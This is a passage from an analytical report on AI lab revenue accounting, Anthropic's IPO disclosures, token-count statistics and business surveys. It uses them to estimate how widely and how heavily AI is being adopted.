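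Suppose an insurer buys $100 of AI through a cloud company's marketplace, and the cloud company keeps $16. Anthropic records $100 of revenue and $16 of marketing expense. For certain partner sales, OpenAI records only its own share, which would be $84 here. Either way the lab keeps $84, so its profit is the same. The accounting rules allow both methods, and the choice depends on whether the lab or the cloud company controls the customer relationship and has to deliver the service. OpenAI normally reports the lower figure, but it gave investors the $70 billion figure because they wanted a number comparable with Anthropic's.

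The two companies have argued about this in public. OpenAI told investors and staff that Anthropic's method inflated its revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic answered that it sets the price and delivers the service, so the whole sale counts as its own revenue. *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, a Chinese-language account by 龙 of Reuters' reporting, describes the exchange and is also the source of the figure of 16 cents in the dollar. Reuters calculated that rate from the roughly $351 million that Anthropic paid Amazon and Google on $2.16 billion of sales in 2025.

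The gross figure is better for forecasting how AI spreads, because it measures what customers spend. OpenAI's customers were paying as much on October 8 as on September 29, and the insurer in the example has spent $100 on AI whichever method the lab uses. The net figure is better for judging whether a lab can pay its bills. It is also safer to add to a cloud company's AI sales, since the gross figure would count the partner's share twice.

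A 16% fee cannot account for the $20 billion gap. Partner sales would have to total $125 billion, but OpenAI's entire gross figure was $70 billion. Partners must keep at least 29% of what they sell for OpenAI, and probably much more, since many customers buy from OpenAI directly. A share that large suggests that partners run the models on their own computers as well as taking the orders, although OpenAI has not published the terms.

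Anthropic's partners have also been taking a larger share of its revenue. Their fees came to between $2.7 billion and $2.8 billion in the first half of 2026, or about 17% of revenue, compared with under 8% in 2025. Haranas (2026), in *Anthropic Spends $2.7 Billion On Channel Partners Ahead Of IPO*, treats $2.7 billion as the total, but the sentence quoted from the filing gives it as the increase over a year earlier. The difference is small because Anthropic's entire sales and marketing expense in the first half of 2025 was only $120 million. Converting Anthropic's gross revenue to net now means deducting about 17%.

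The change in accounting method may also have affected OpenAI's reported growth. According to the September report, the run rate had risen by more than 70% since the start of the third quarter, while Landymore reports 50% growth between the second and third quarters. If the larger figure compares a net run rate at the start of the quarter with a gross one at the end, some of the growth came from the accounting change.

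### Adding the two labs together

Epoch AI follows the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic because the total doesn't change when one lab takes customers from the other. You and Bye put it at $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the end of 2025. The August total appears to be an unadjusted sum of $65 billion for Anthropic and a little over $40 billion for OpenAI, which would mean it adds a gross figure to a net one.

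Counting both companies' revenue on the same basis changes the total considerably. Subtracting 17% from Anthropic's figure gives a net total of about $94 billion. Raising OpenAI's figure by 40%, the increase from $50 billion to $70 billion, gives a gross total of about $121 billion.

Mixing the two reporting bases distorts the growth rate less than the level. The mixed series grew 3.5-fold in about eight months, and a consistent one would have grown about 3.2-fold on either basis. The mixed series grew faster because Anthropic, the faster-growing company, reports on the more generous basis. The 3.2-fold figure assumes that partners' share of OpenAI's sales stayed constant during the year, which nobody outside the company can confirm. A forecaster can still use the mixed series for its trend, but should not quote its level as what customers pay.

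### What Anthropic's prospectus discloses

The best public evidence of who pays a frontier lab is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, and the November amendment, which added third-quarter figures.

Anthropic's revenue history is short. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) lists sales of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024, $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. In the first quarter of 2025, computing and infrastructure cost 251% of revenue, so investors were paying for most of it. That percentage was more than four times as high as in the third quarter of 2026.

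The roughly 11,900 customers that had each paid at least $100,000 in the year to September accounted for $26.1 billion, or 74%, of Anthropic's revenue, an average of $2.2 million each. About 40 million smaller customers supplied the other 26%, or some $230 each, close to the $240 annual price of the company's basic paid plan. Anthropic's revenue therefore mainly reflects how intensively about 12,000 organisations use its models.

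The customer retention figure supports this. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier were together spending about nine times as much. Its quarterly sales rose about twelvefold over the year. If both figures cover the same period, those customers account for roughly three-quarters of current revenue.

Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $8.3 billion, and 21% in the third quarter. Revenue is becoming less concentrated, since two unnamed customers each supplied 12% in 2025 and none has exceeded 10% in 2026. But losing one of the top five could still reduce sales by several percent.

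Half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year. According to Fried, those customers' spending on Anthropic was less than 0.1% of their total expenses in the third quarter. At that rate, a firm with expenses of $20 billion a year would typically pay Anthropic less than $20 million. The technology analyst Ben Bajarin takes the low share as a sign that adoption is still early. The share would also be low if large firms had tried the models and found only a few uses for them. The retention figure favours Bajarin's reading, since customers who had found little use for the models would not be spending nine times as much. But that figure covers all customers, and the heaviest coders may dominate it.

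Anthropic also estimated that 5% to 7% of its nine-month revenue, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers who broke its usage policies or commercial terms. Some outside experts think much of this is distillation, in which a developer sends a model an enormous number of queries and trains its own model on the answers. Such spending is investment-driven, because the buyer uses the answers to build a product to sell later.

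Lower prices, by contrast, can make revenue grow more slowly than use. New model prices and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). Without them, sales would have grown by about 52% instead of 47%, so use probably grew faster than revenue.

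### Marketplace sales and start-up customers

Cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). All three companies own shares in Anthropic and sell it computing, and Amazon had invested $18 billion by June 2026. The 48% share does not establish that about half of Anthropic's revenue is its investors' own money.

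However, the money usually comes from customers. A bank that already buys cloud services from Amazon can add Anthropic's models to the same account. The bank pays Amazon out of its operating budget, and Amazon keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. If Amazon sold its Anthropic shares, the bank would still want the models and could still pay for them. This counts as end-user-driven demand because it would continue without outside capital, except to the extent that Amazon subsidised the price, for instance by giving the bank free credit.

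Amazon holds $6.2 billion of older, interest-free loans to Anthropic. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes how, when the loans fall due, Amazon may choose to recover the money by holding back sums it owes Anthropic under their commercial agreements. If those sums included customers' payments, the customers would still have paid in full, but Anthropic would have debt cancelled instead of receiving cash.

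The three cloud companies also buy Anthropic's models for themselves. When Amazon's programmers use a model and Amazon pays for it from its operating budget, that is end use like any other firm's. When a cloud company builds the model into a product that it sells at a loss, part of what it pays Anthropic is a bet on later sales. Anthropic has not disclosed how much of its sales to the three falls into each category.

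When an AI lab sells to a venture-funded start-up, part of the payment may come from the start-up's investors, and the lab's accounts would not show how much. The sale can look like ordinary revenue because the start-up buys directly, holds no shares in the lab and pays on time.

The share of lab revenue that comes from start-ups is hard to estimate. The nearest published figure is the 25% of Anthropic's revenue that comes from its five largest customers, which the company has not named. Those five paid an average of about $1.7 billion each in nine months, which only a handful of start-ups could afford, so some of them are probably large established companies. But many smaller start-ups outside the top five also bring in revenue. A range of 10% to 25% seems reasonable, but it is a judgement, and a single disclosure from either lab could overturn it.

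Start-ups also switch suppliers quickly. Sacra cites a November report that Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a rival legal product. Cursor has built its own coding model on top of one from the Chinese company Moonshot. In both cases a lab may lose revenue while end users keep using the start-up's product as before.

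### From the headline to end-user revenue

The headline total for the two labs in late 2026 is $130 billion, the sum of Sacra's $80 billion for Anthropic and $50 billion for OpenAI. The table converts this total into low and high estimates of what end users pay, annualized and before any partner takes its share.

| Step | Low | High |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, gross | $68 billion | $80 billion |
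| OpenAI, gross | $60 billion | $70 billion |
| Total paid by customers | $128 billion | $150 billion |
| Less customers who break the terms | $9 billion | $0 |
| Less start-ups' spending of investors' money | $16 billion | $3 billion |
| End-user revenue | $103 billion | $147 billion |

For Anthropic, the low case multiplies the filed third-quarter sales by four, and the high case uses Sacra's estimate for the end of October. The filed number is more reliable, but as a quarterly average it reflects the pace of sales around the middle of August.

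OpenAI's $50 billion is net of its partners' share, so both cases add that share back. The high case uses the gross figure of $70 billion that OpenAI gave investors. The low case assumes that partners keep 17% of OpenAI's gross revenue, as they do of Anthropic's, which gives $60 billion. The low case may be too cautious, but nobody outside the company has been able to inspect the calculation behind the $70 billion.

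The low case removes 7%, the top of Anthropic's range, for customers who break the terms. It applies the same rate to OpenAI, which has published no figure. The high case removes nothing, since these customers may still be using and paying for the output.

The low case assumes that start-ups provide 25% of sales and that their investors fund half of that spending. The high case assumes that start-ups provide 10% of sales and that investors fund a fifth of that spending. These are the weakest numbers in the table. The low case may also deduct some money twice, because a start-up that distils a lab's models would be counted in both the start-up and distillation deductions.

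The resulting range is $103 billion to $147 billion, which includes the headline figure. Adding back the customer money that OpenAI's net accounting leaves out roughly offsets what the other steps remove. The four sources of uncertainty each add $9 billion to $13 billion to the width of the range, so better information on any one would narrow it only modestly.

The table counts companies' spending on AI experiments as end use, even though many of those experiments may end. It also includes OpenAI's advertising income. Advertisers are not the people using the chatbot, but their payments help fund it, and OpenAI describes the business only as "scaling rapidly." The estimate leaves out the revenue that application companies such as Cursor keep rather than pass on to the labs, so end users' total spending on AI is higher.

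These figures are annual rates based on the pace in autumn 2026, so they shouldn't be compared directly with Azhar's $110 billion, which customers paid over a whole year. The labs keep less than these figures, about $106 billion to $116 billion a year before any deduction for start-ups or rule-breakers. That is the amount to compare with their computing bills.

### OpenAI's plateau

At the end of November 2026 OpenAI's run rate was roughly $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's own plan. Forlini and Landymore both take this from a *Wall Street Journal* report that relied on anonymous sources. A shortfall of about 20% implies that the plan was for about $62 billion.

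Two other pieces of evidence support the report. The $50 billion that Mills gave on October 8 came from a different outlet, which makes the starting point more reliable. TickerTrends (2026), a company that sells estimates of business figures, put the rise at only 1.9% between October 2 and November 25, to $56.25 billion. That is about 12% above the reported figure, and its estimates jumped 9% in the eight days before October 2, so they are too noisy to distinguish 2% growth from 5%. But they had grown 13% in the four weeks to September 24, and the slowdown from that pace is much larger than the noise.

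"Flat" is still an approximation, because $48 billion and $52 billion both round to $50 billion, which would hide a rise from one to the other. In its reply to Forlini, OpenAI did not dispute the figure but pointed out that its enterprise run rate had doubled in the third quarter, before the plateau began.

The reports blame the poor reception of GPT-6.2, the company's latest model, and say that customers have not increased their spending. Rivals were doing better. Google's newest model was gaining share on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many companies' models, and Sacra estimates that Anthropic added $15 billion to its run rate between July and October.

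The order of events suggests that customers were switching between the two labs. In the third quarter OpenAI's business sales doubled while Anthropic's growth slowed, and Mowshowitz attributed part of Anthropic's weakness to unpopular models and a strong release from OpenAI. Then OpenAI stalled after a disappointing release of its own. Sacra notes that many companies use both labs and move work between them as new models come out. A stall at one lab may therefore reflect only a change in which model customers prefer.

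Overall growth in lab revenue did slow, though. On the mixed basis, the two labs' combined run rate rose from about $105 billion in the summer to $130 billion at the end of October, an increase of 24% in roughly three months. Earlier in the year it had been growing by about 65% every three months, and a forecaster extending that trend would have expected more than $170 billion by the end of October. Some of the slowdown may come from price cuts, which both labs have made, because revenue can stay flat while usage grows.

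OpenAI's plateau should therefore lower a diffusion forecast only a little. If total use is growing steadily, the chance that one of the two leading labs stalls for two months after a weak release is perhaps one in four. If total use is stalling, the chance might be one in two. These rough judgements give a likelihood ratio of about 2 in favour of a general stall, but Anthropic's growth up to October is evidence against one. The fall in combined growth deserves more weight, because switching between the two labs cannot explain it.

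The plateau has a larger effect on how much of OpenAI's spending investors are covering. According to Landymore, OpenAI lost $13.5 billion on its operations in the latest quarter. An annual run rate of $50 billion is $12.5 billion a quarter, so customers were paying for at most about half of its costs. OpenAI reportedly has $130 billion in hand and expects to use up $45 billion this year, so it can keep buying computing long after its sales stop growing.

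Anthropic's fourth-quarter sales, the next firm figure, will not show whether the stall has spread. If its run rate stayed at $80 billion from the end of October, sales for the quarter would be about $19.8 billion. If it kept growing at the autumn's pace, they would be about $20.7 billion. That difference is smaller than the likely error in Sacra's estimate, so a forecaster will have to wait for sales in the first quarter of 2027, when the gap between the two cases will be much larger.

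## Reading token counts and usage records

Unlike a lab's revenue, a token count doesn't depend on prices or on how the lab books sales through partners, and it includes people who use AI for free. But the number of tokens a model needs for one piece of work has risen sharply, so a count can multiply even when people use AI for little more work than before.

### Who publishes the counts

Google has the longest run of public token counts. It gives a monthly total for all its products and a per-minute rate for its application programming interfaces (APIs), through which other companies' software sends requests to Google's models. Google's chief executive gave the monthly totals for May of 2024, 2025 and 2026 in *I/O 2026* (Pichai, 2026), and Google (2025) gave those for July and October 2025. Most of the API rates come from *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026).

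| Published | All Google products, tokens a month | Google's APIs, tokens a minute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2024 | 9.7 trillion | – |
| May 2025 | 480 trillion | – |
| July 2025 | 980 trillion | – |
| October 2025 | 1,300 trillion | 7 billion |
| February 2026 | – | 10 billion |
| April 2026 | – | 16 billion |
| May 2026 | 3,200 trillion | 19 billion |
| July 2026 | – | 22 billion |
| October 2026 | – | nearly 32 billion |

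At 19 billion tokens a minute, the APIs processed about 820 trillion in a 30-day month, roughly a quarter of the May 2026 total. Most of the rest presumably came from Google's own products, such as Search and the Gemini chatbot. If that share has held, October's API rate implies a total of more than 5 quadrillion tokens a month. Growth in the total slowed from about 50-fold in the year to May 2025 to nearly sevenfold in the following year.

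Microsoft tends to count large customers instead. On its July 2026 earnings call, Microsoft (2026) reported that the number of customers using tokens at a pace of a trillion a year on Foundry, its platform for building AI software, had quadrupled in a year. A quarter earlier, it had reported that more than 300 customers, about 0.3% of Foundry's 100,000, were on track to use a trillion that year. This count can rise without any new customers. A firm that used 300 billion tokens last year will pass a trillion this year if it runs the same tasks on a model that needs four times as many tokens.

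OpenAI's API figure, like Google's, covers requests from developers and leaves out the company's own chatbot. OpenAI put it at 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025, close to Google's 7 billion that month. OpenRouter publishes the traffic through its own service, split by model. Software developers account for much of that traffic, so it is a better guide to which models they prefer than to how much AI people use. China's National Data Administration put the country's total at 30 trillion tokens a day in mid-2025, up from 100 billion at the start of 2024. That is about 900 trillion a month, slightly less than Google processed in July 2025. The OpenAI and Chinese figures are more than a year old and probably far too low now.

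### From tokens to tasks

A token count is the product of three things:

tokens = users × tasks per user × tokens per task

If tokens grow tenfold while tokens per task grow fivefold, the number of tasks has only doubled. The doubling might come from twice as many users, which would raise the adoption rate, or from the same users doing twice as many tasks, which would raise only the intensity of use.

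Revenue also depends on a fourth term, the price per token. If that price falls to a quarter, ten times the tokens bring in only 2.5 times the revenue. If those tokens complete twice as many tasks, customers pay 25% more per task, even though each token is much cheaper.

Google's API token rate rose about 4.6-fold in the year to October 2026. In OpenRouter's December 2025 study of some 100 trillion tokens of its own traffic, the average prompt had grown about fourfold in a little under two years, or slightly more than doubled each year. If prompts from Google's customers grew at the same rate, the number of requests they sent only about doubled in the year to October. The number of tasks probably grew less, because more of the work has moved to AI agents, which send many requests to finish one task. The estimate is rough, since OpenRouter's developers may not resemble Google's customers.

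Google's API traffic also grew faster than its number of developers over a shorter period. Google counted more than 8.5 million monthly developers building with its models in May 2026 and more than 9 million in July, a rise of about 6%. Its API traffic rose about 16% over the same two months.

For the Gemini app, Google has published the first two terms but not the third. Monthly users rose from 400 million to 900 million in the year to May 2026, and daily requests rose more than sevenfold, so each user was sending about three times as many requests. Microsoft's figures for its Copilot assistant are of the same kind. Conversations per user nearly doubled in the year to July, and Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, reports that daily users grew more than fivefold in the year to October. If both rates applied to the same period and product, conversations would have risen about tenfold.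 Requests and conversations are closer to tasks than tokens are, so forecasters should use them when available.

Dividing token counts by tokens per task can also understate growth in real use. Tokens per task may rise because the model uses more tokens for the same job, which is inflation, or because people give it bigger jobs, which is deeper use. If a programmer used to ask for one function and now asks an agent for a whole feature, each request counts as one task, but the feature replaces much more of the programmer's own work.

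### What raises the count without more use

Most leading models now write out long reasoning before they answer, and providers bill for that reasoning as output. For the same question, a model that writes 3,000 tokens of reasoning before a 300-token reply produces eleven times the output of a model that gives a 300-token reply directly.

Agents add far more tokens because the model rereads earlier text at every step. A model retains nothing between requests, so the agent's software must resend the whole job so far each time: the instructions, the files it has opened and the results of earlier steps. Suppose an agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code, adds 2,000 tokens at each step, and finishes in 50 steps. The job contains about 118,000 tokens, but the model reads 3.45 million, or 29 times as many. If the job takes 100 steps, the model reads 11.9 million, so doubling the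 steps more than triples the count.

Providers store the repeated part in a cache and charge less for reading it again, so the bill rises less than the token count. In records from coding tools, Wong, Das and Dhami (2026, *The Token Efficiency Index*) found that even the lowest-scoring organisation in their sample got 73.6% of its input from the cache. Their benchmark for the best was 99.3%. The share in the 50-step example, about 97%, falls between the two. Most of a coding agent's token count can therefore be the same text processed again.

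AI answers in search results raise token counts even though users did not ask for them. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had more than 2.5 billion monthly users in May 2026, against 900 million for the Gemini app, which people choose to open. Google doesn't publish the tokens behind the summaries. If each user saw one a day at 1,000 tokens, they would add 75 trillion tokens a month, about 2% of Google's total. At 10,000 tokens, which is plausible if the model reads several web pages first, they would add 750 trillion, nearly a quarter. The two kinds of use have since become harder to separate. In the *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) described merging AI Overviews with AI Mode, the chatbot-style search that users select themselves. *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'* (Kanchwala) also reports that AI Mode queries are about three times as long as ordinary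 searches.

A token total also mixes free use with paid use. Alphabet's October results included no figure for paying AI subscribers or for the Gemini app's revenue, so an outsider cannot tell how much of the traffic would continue if Google stopped paying for it. Rival developers also add to the total when they distill a model, using its outputs to train their own.

Labs also use their own models heavily. Google's developer tools processed half a trillion tokens a day for its own staff in March 2026 and more than three trillion a day by May. The May rate is about 90 trillion tokens a month, or 3% of the company's total if the total includes internal use. That share is small, but it would not stay small for long if internal use kept growing sixfold every two months. Pichai said the work helps improve the next model, so it counts as investment.

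OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* in November 2026 that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Over 250 working days, that is $600,000 a year, more than 4,000 times what the median company on Ramp was spending on AI per employee. No customer paid for this use, and the computing cost OpenAI less than list price. If the company had 1,000 such researchers, their use would be worth $600 million a year at list prices, little more than 1% of its run rate. The use per researcher matters more than the total, because it suggests how much AI one person can use without being charged.

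Some employers have made the token count a target. The Information reported in April 2026 that a leaderboard on Meta's internal network ranked employees by the tokens they used, and that staff had used about 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. Meta took the leaderboard down within days. The total averages about 700 million tokens for each of Meta's roughly 85,000 employees, including those who don't write code, which is enough for some 170 long coding tasks per person. A few very heavy users, or agents left running, could account for much of it. Without a count from before the ranking began, nobody can tell how much of the total was useful work and how much was competition.

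Managers who pay the bills have less reason to reward volume. Pichai said in May that many companies had already used up their token budgets for the year. Millward reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, doesn't want customers "token-maxxing", or using as many tokens as possible whatever the result. Buyers who cut waste will lower the token count without using AI for less work.

Other changes also push the count below real use. Microsoft reported that one of its own coding models used 10% fewer tokens at the median while programmers accepted more of its suggestions. In October Google limited free Gemini accounts to its lightest model, which probably needs fewer tokens per answer. Separately, lower prices can reduce the labs' revenue even if the token count stays the same. Pichai calculated that if the largest corporate users, at about a trillion tokens a day, moved 80% of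 their work to Google's cheaper Gemini 3.5 Flash, they would save more than $1 billion a year.

### The ChatGPT Enterprise records

Usage records from paying workplaces avoid several of these problems. *How Organizations Use AI*, an August 2026 study, uses OpenAI's own records of ChatGPT Enterprise, a version of the chatbot that employers buy and manage for their staff. It covers organisations that bought the product between January 2024 and March 2026. The researchers counted each organisation's weekly messages, active users and output tokens, including weeks when nobody used the product.

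They drew smaller samples from these records for particular questions. To see which workers use the product, they sampled 17.4 million messages from 1,764 organisations with usable job titles, six months after each organisation had bought it. To see what workers use it for, they had software sort 8.7 million messages from 973 of these organisations into 60 kinds of task. No researcher read the messages.

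Output tokens rose sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and nearly fourfold among organisations that were already customers in June 2025. If the June total is 1, existing customers reached about 4 by March and newer ones added about 3, so each group supplied about half of the increase of 6. New adoption probably explains less than half of the growth, because the newer customers also had some months to increase their use.

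The researchers interpret the rise among existing customers as deeper demand, and some of it surely is. But growth sped up in early 2026 for early and late customers alike, which they attribute to something that affected customers broadly. Either a new model that wrote longer answers or a better model that attracted more work would produce this pattern in output tokens. Growth in messages for the same groups would help separate these explanations. Coding agents are not the cause, since OpenAI's agent, Codex, generated only a small part of the output.

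The researchers also matched customer accounts to American listed companies, using a curated list and a language model. They kept only a random sample of the matches to avoid revealing the size of OpenAI's business. This left 417 companies whose usage overlapped with a financial year on record, which they compared with 11,784 listed companies that had no matching account.

| Median, 2024 | ChatGPT Enterprise customers | Other listed companies |
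| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $2,275 million | $210 million |
| Employees | 2,934 | 424 |
| Market value | $4,997 million | $316 million |
| Research spending | $113 million | $9.9 million |

Companies in the top quarter by revenue were 6.9 percentage points more likely to become customers than the rest, after allowing for industry and year. Companies that had previously spent more per employee on research, administration and sales were also more likely to buy. Among customers, larger companies used the product less per employee. The financial measures explained only about 5% to 11% of the variation in who adopted, so a forecaster could not use them to predict which firm will buy next. The comparison group includes firms that use rival products, which the researchers think may make the differences look smaller than they are.

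Use was spread across roles within firms. At the average organisation, managers and directors made up 24% of weekly users, and engineers and other technical staff 11%. Early-career workers were only 7% of users but sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user at the same firm. These are shares of users, not of staff, so they don't measure what proportion of a firm's accountants, for example, use the product.

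The study doesn't cover use through personal accounts, APIs or other companies' products, and its comparison with other firms excludes private ones. Its worker and task samples include only organisations still active after six months. It doesn't measure whether the work got better. It reports growth as an index, so readers cannot work out the number of tokens or customers.

Three of the five researchers work for OpenAI, and the other two, David Holtz of Columbia Business School and Prasanna Tambe of Wharton, were its paid contractors on the study. OpenAI sells the product and holds the data, which makes the results hard for outsiders to check. These ties are less of a concern for the growth rates, which are simple calculations, than for the choice of which figures to publish. Figures over time for messages per customer, or the share of customers who cancel, would be more useful for judging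 how fast AI is spreading.

### How widely spending varies

Wong and colleagues started with Tokscale, a public leaderboard where developers choose to display their use of AI coding tools. They grouped 75 accounts into 39 organisations, 20 of which had a single account, and added up each organisation's spending over the 120 days to July 16, 2026. Totals ranged from $85 to $118,000. No organisation had more than 14 accounts, so the highest spender spent at least 99 times as much per account as the lowest.

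The sample is small and its members volunteered, probably because they were proud of their use, so it cannot show what a typical firm spends. The index is less useful than the spending data. It scores each organisation from 0 to 100 on how well it reuses stored text and how much it relies on expensive models, and 36 of the 39 score above 90. Two ways of weighting the same three measures produced almost unrelated rankings, with a correlation of 0.14. The researchers did not measure what the tokens achieved, so a high score means the tokens were cheap, whether or not they were useful. All three researchers work for Yasu, which offers tools for managing AI costs, and their software recommended improvements to every organisation in the sample.

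Because spending varies so widely between customers, a few heavy users can sharply raise a total. If one customer in a hundred uses 100 times as much as each of the others, that customer accounts for about half of all tokens. If its use doubles, the total rises by about half, even though the other 99 customers use no more than before. A few heavy users have much less effect on the median. Wong and colleagues cite payments data from Ramp in which the median business's AI spending rose fourfold in the year to February 2026. That is better evidence of spreading use than a fourfold rise in a provider's total would be.

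### A checklist for a published token figure

- Find out whose tokens the figure covers: customers' software, the company's own products, its own staff, or all of them. Google's API rate covers only the first.
- Convert it to a common unit. Multiplying a per-minute rate by 43,200 gives a 30-day month.
- Check whether it counts text the model reads as well as text it writes. A growth rate for output tokens, such as the one for ChatGPT Enterprise, leaves out the rereading that agents do, so it should not be compared directly with growth in tokens processed.
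- Use the company's own growth rate where there is one. Google's rounded API figures suggest 45% growth between July and October 2026, but the company reported 40%.
- Look for users, requests or conversations over the same period. If there are none, assume that tokens per task have at least doubled in a year, and divide by that.
- Check what the company launched or switched on. From December 1, 2026, Microsoft's Copilot licences for small businesses charge for extra use by default, up to an adjustable limit, so a jump in paid consumption early in 2027 may partly reflect the new setting.
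- Allow for customers who switched from a rival. The measurement firm Comscore put Gemini's share of American chatbot prompts at 30% in June 2026, up from 17% in January. That alone would raise Gemini's prompts by about 75% if total use were flat. Comscore did not publish its margins of error.
- Set the count beside revenue. Google's cloud revenue slightly more than doubled in the year in which its API tokens rose 4.6-fold. Cloud revenue includes much besides AI models, so the gap is only a prompt to look for price cuts, longer prompts or free use.
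- Check whether the provider was short of chips. Google said in July that it was, and in that case the count partly measures how much computing it had, and demand may have been higher.

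## Reading surveys of AI use by firms and workers

Token counts measure how much text the models process, so a forecaster who wants to know how many firms or people use AI needs surveys. For the last weeks of 2025, American surveys gave adoption rates of 18%, 41%, 54% and 78%, and records of company payments gave 47%. Most of the variation comes from who answered and what counted as use.

### Four American measures

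The largest of these surveys is the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every two weeks. According to the Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026), it samples about 1.2 million employer businesses each year, divides them into six panels and invites one panel at a time, so each business gets the questions once every twelve weeks. Answering is voluntary, and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* gives a response rate of around 10% for the winter of 2025–26, or about 117,000 businesses. The Bureau weights the replies to match the country's mix of states, industries and firm sizes, but this doesn't correct the results if AI users are more likely to reply than non-users of the same size in the same industry.

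The Census sample for the year to July 2026 came from a 2023 register, so it left out firms founded since then. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found that younger firms use AI more, so the omission probably makes the Census rate a little low.

Because each survey reaches a different panel, part of any change from one to the next is due to chance. The national rate fell from 18.9% to 17.5% in two weeks in early 2026 and then recovered, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which tabulates every estimate since November 2025. An average of six surveys in a row covers every panel once and is steadier, but it can still be misleading. For example, in September 2025 the investment firm Apollo charted what looked like a slowdown among large firms, but in 2026 the rate for firms with at least 250 workers rose from about 30% in February to 40.7%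 in October, according to Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026).

The Real-Time Population Survey questions 5,000 to 6,000 individuals each quarter. It covers only generative AI, meaning tools such as ChatGPT that produce text, images, audio or video. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff note that compares the surveys, reports that 40.7% of workers used generative AI for their jobs in November 2025. The core question sets no minimum, so someone who uses a chatbot at work once a month can truthfully say yes. About 35% had used it in the previous week and 12% daily.

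The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's Survey of Business Uncertainty asked executives about AI in November 2025 and received 1,032 replies. It treated seven technologies as AI, including robotics, autonomous vehicles and machine learning for data processing, so a warehouse with robots and no chatbot counts as a user. Counting only firms that generate text with language models lowers the rate of AI use from 78% to 54%. Executives may know more about their firms than the people who fill in the Census form, 10% to 11% of whom answered "do not know" in late 2025. But Allen suggests that senior leaders may feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency.

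The payments platform Ramp's index gives the share of its customers that paid for an AI product or service in a given month, without surveying them. The index misses free tools, AI features inside other software, and how heavily firms use what they buy, according to *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog. It also misses purchases made outside Ramp, and it counts subscriptions that nobody uses, as Benaich (2026) points out in *AI adoption in 2026*.

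| Measure | Who supplies the answer | What counts as use | Results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey | About 20,000 businesses every two weeks | Use "in any of its business functions" in the past two weeks | 18% of firms in December 2025, 25.0% in late October 2026 |
| Real-Time Population Survey | 5,000 to 6,000 individuals a quarter | Yes to "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" | 41% of workers in November 2025, about 43% by August 2026 |
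| Survey of Business Uncertainty | 1,032 executives | The firm uses any of seven AI technologies | 78% weighted by employment in November 2025; 54% for language models |
| Ramp AI Index | Payment records of more than 85,000 businesses | Any payment for AI in the month | 46.6% in December 2025, 55.9% in September 2026 |

The levels in the table are not comparable, but the changes are similar after allowing for the different starting points. Between December 2025 and September 2026 the Ramp index rose by 9 percentage points and the Census rate by 6. Percentage points are a poor way to compare a series near 50% with one near 20%, because the higher series has fewer non-users left to convert. The ratio of users to non-users avoids much of this problem. It rose from 0.87 to 1.27 on Ramp and from 0.22 to 0.31 in the Census data, or about 45% in both cases. The close match over a single nine-month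 period may be luck, but it suggests that Ramp's customers, who started far ahead of the average firm, have been increasing their use at a pace similar to that of firms overall.

In October 2026, the British Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade published *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026*, a survey that covers the share of businesses using AI, the percentage of staff who use it, how often they use it and what the business spends. This design is more useful than the core Census question, which yields only a yes, a no or a "do not know", to a forecaster who wants to follow adoption and intensity in the same firms. For a direct comparison between countries, Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives at American, British, German and Australian firms and found that 69% of the firms actively used AI. This figure is much closer to the Atlanta survey's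 than to the Census Bureau's, as one would expect, because the Atlanta survey also relies on executives.

### Counting firms and counting workers

The same Census Bureau survey answers for the turn of 2026 give an AI use rate of 18% when every firm counts equally and 32% when firms are weighted by their number of workers.

Suppose an economy has 90 firms with 5 workers each, 16% of which use AI, and 10 firms with 500 workers each, 37% of which use AI. The 37% is the Census Bureau's figure for firms with at least 250 workers, from *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (May 2026).

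| | Firms | Workers | Firms using AI | Workers at those firms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small firms | 90 | 450 | 14.4 | 72 |
| Large firms | 10 | 5,000 | 3.7 | 1,850 |
| Total | 100 | 5,450 | 18.1 | 1,922 |
| Adoption rate | | | 18% of firms | 35% of employment |

The distribution of firm sizes in the American economy is even more lopsided. According to Allen's figures, firms with fewer than 50 workers make up 95% of all firms and employ 27% of workers, while firms with 250 or more make up 0.9% and employ 56%. The firm-weighted rate therefore almost entirely measures adoption by small businesses. If every firm with at least 250 workers adopted AI, the rate would rise by about half a percentage point.

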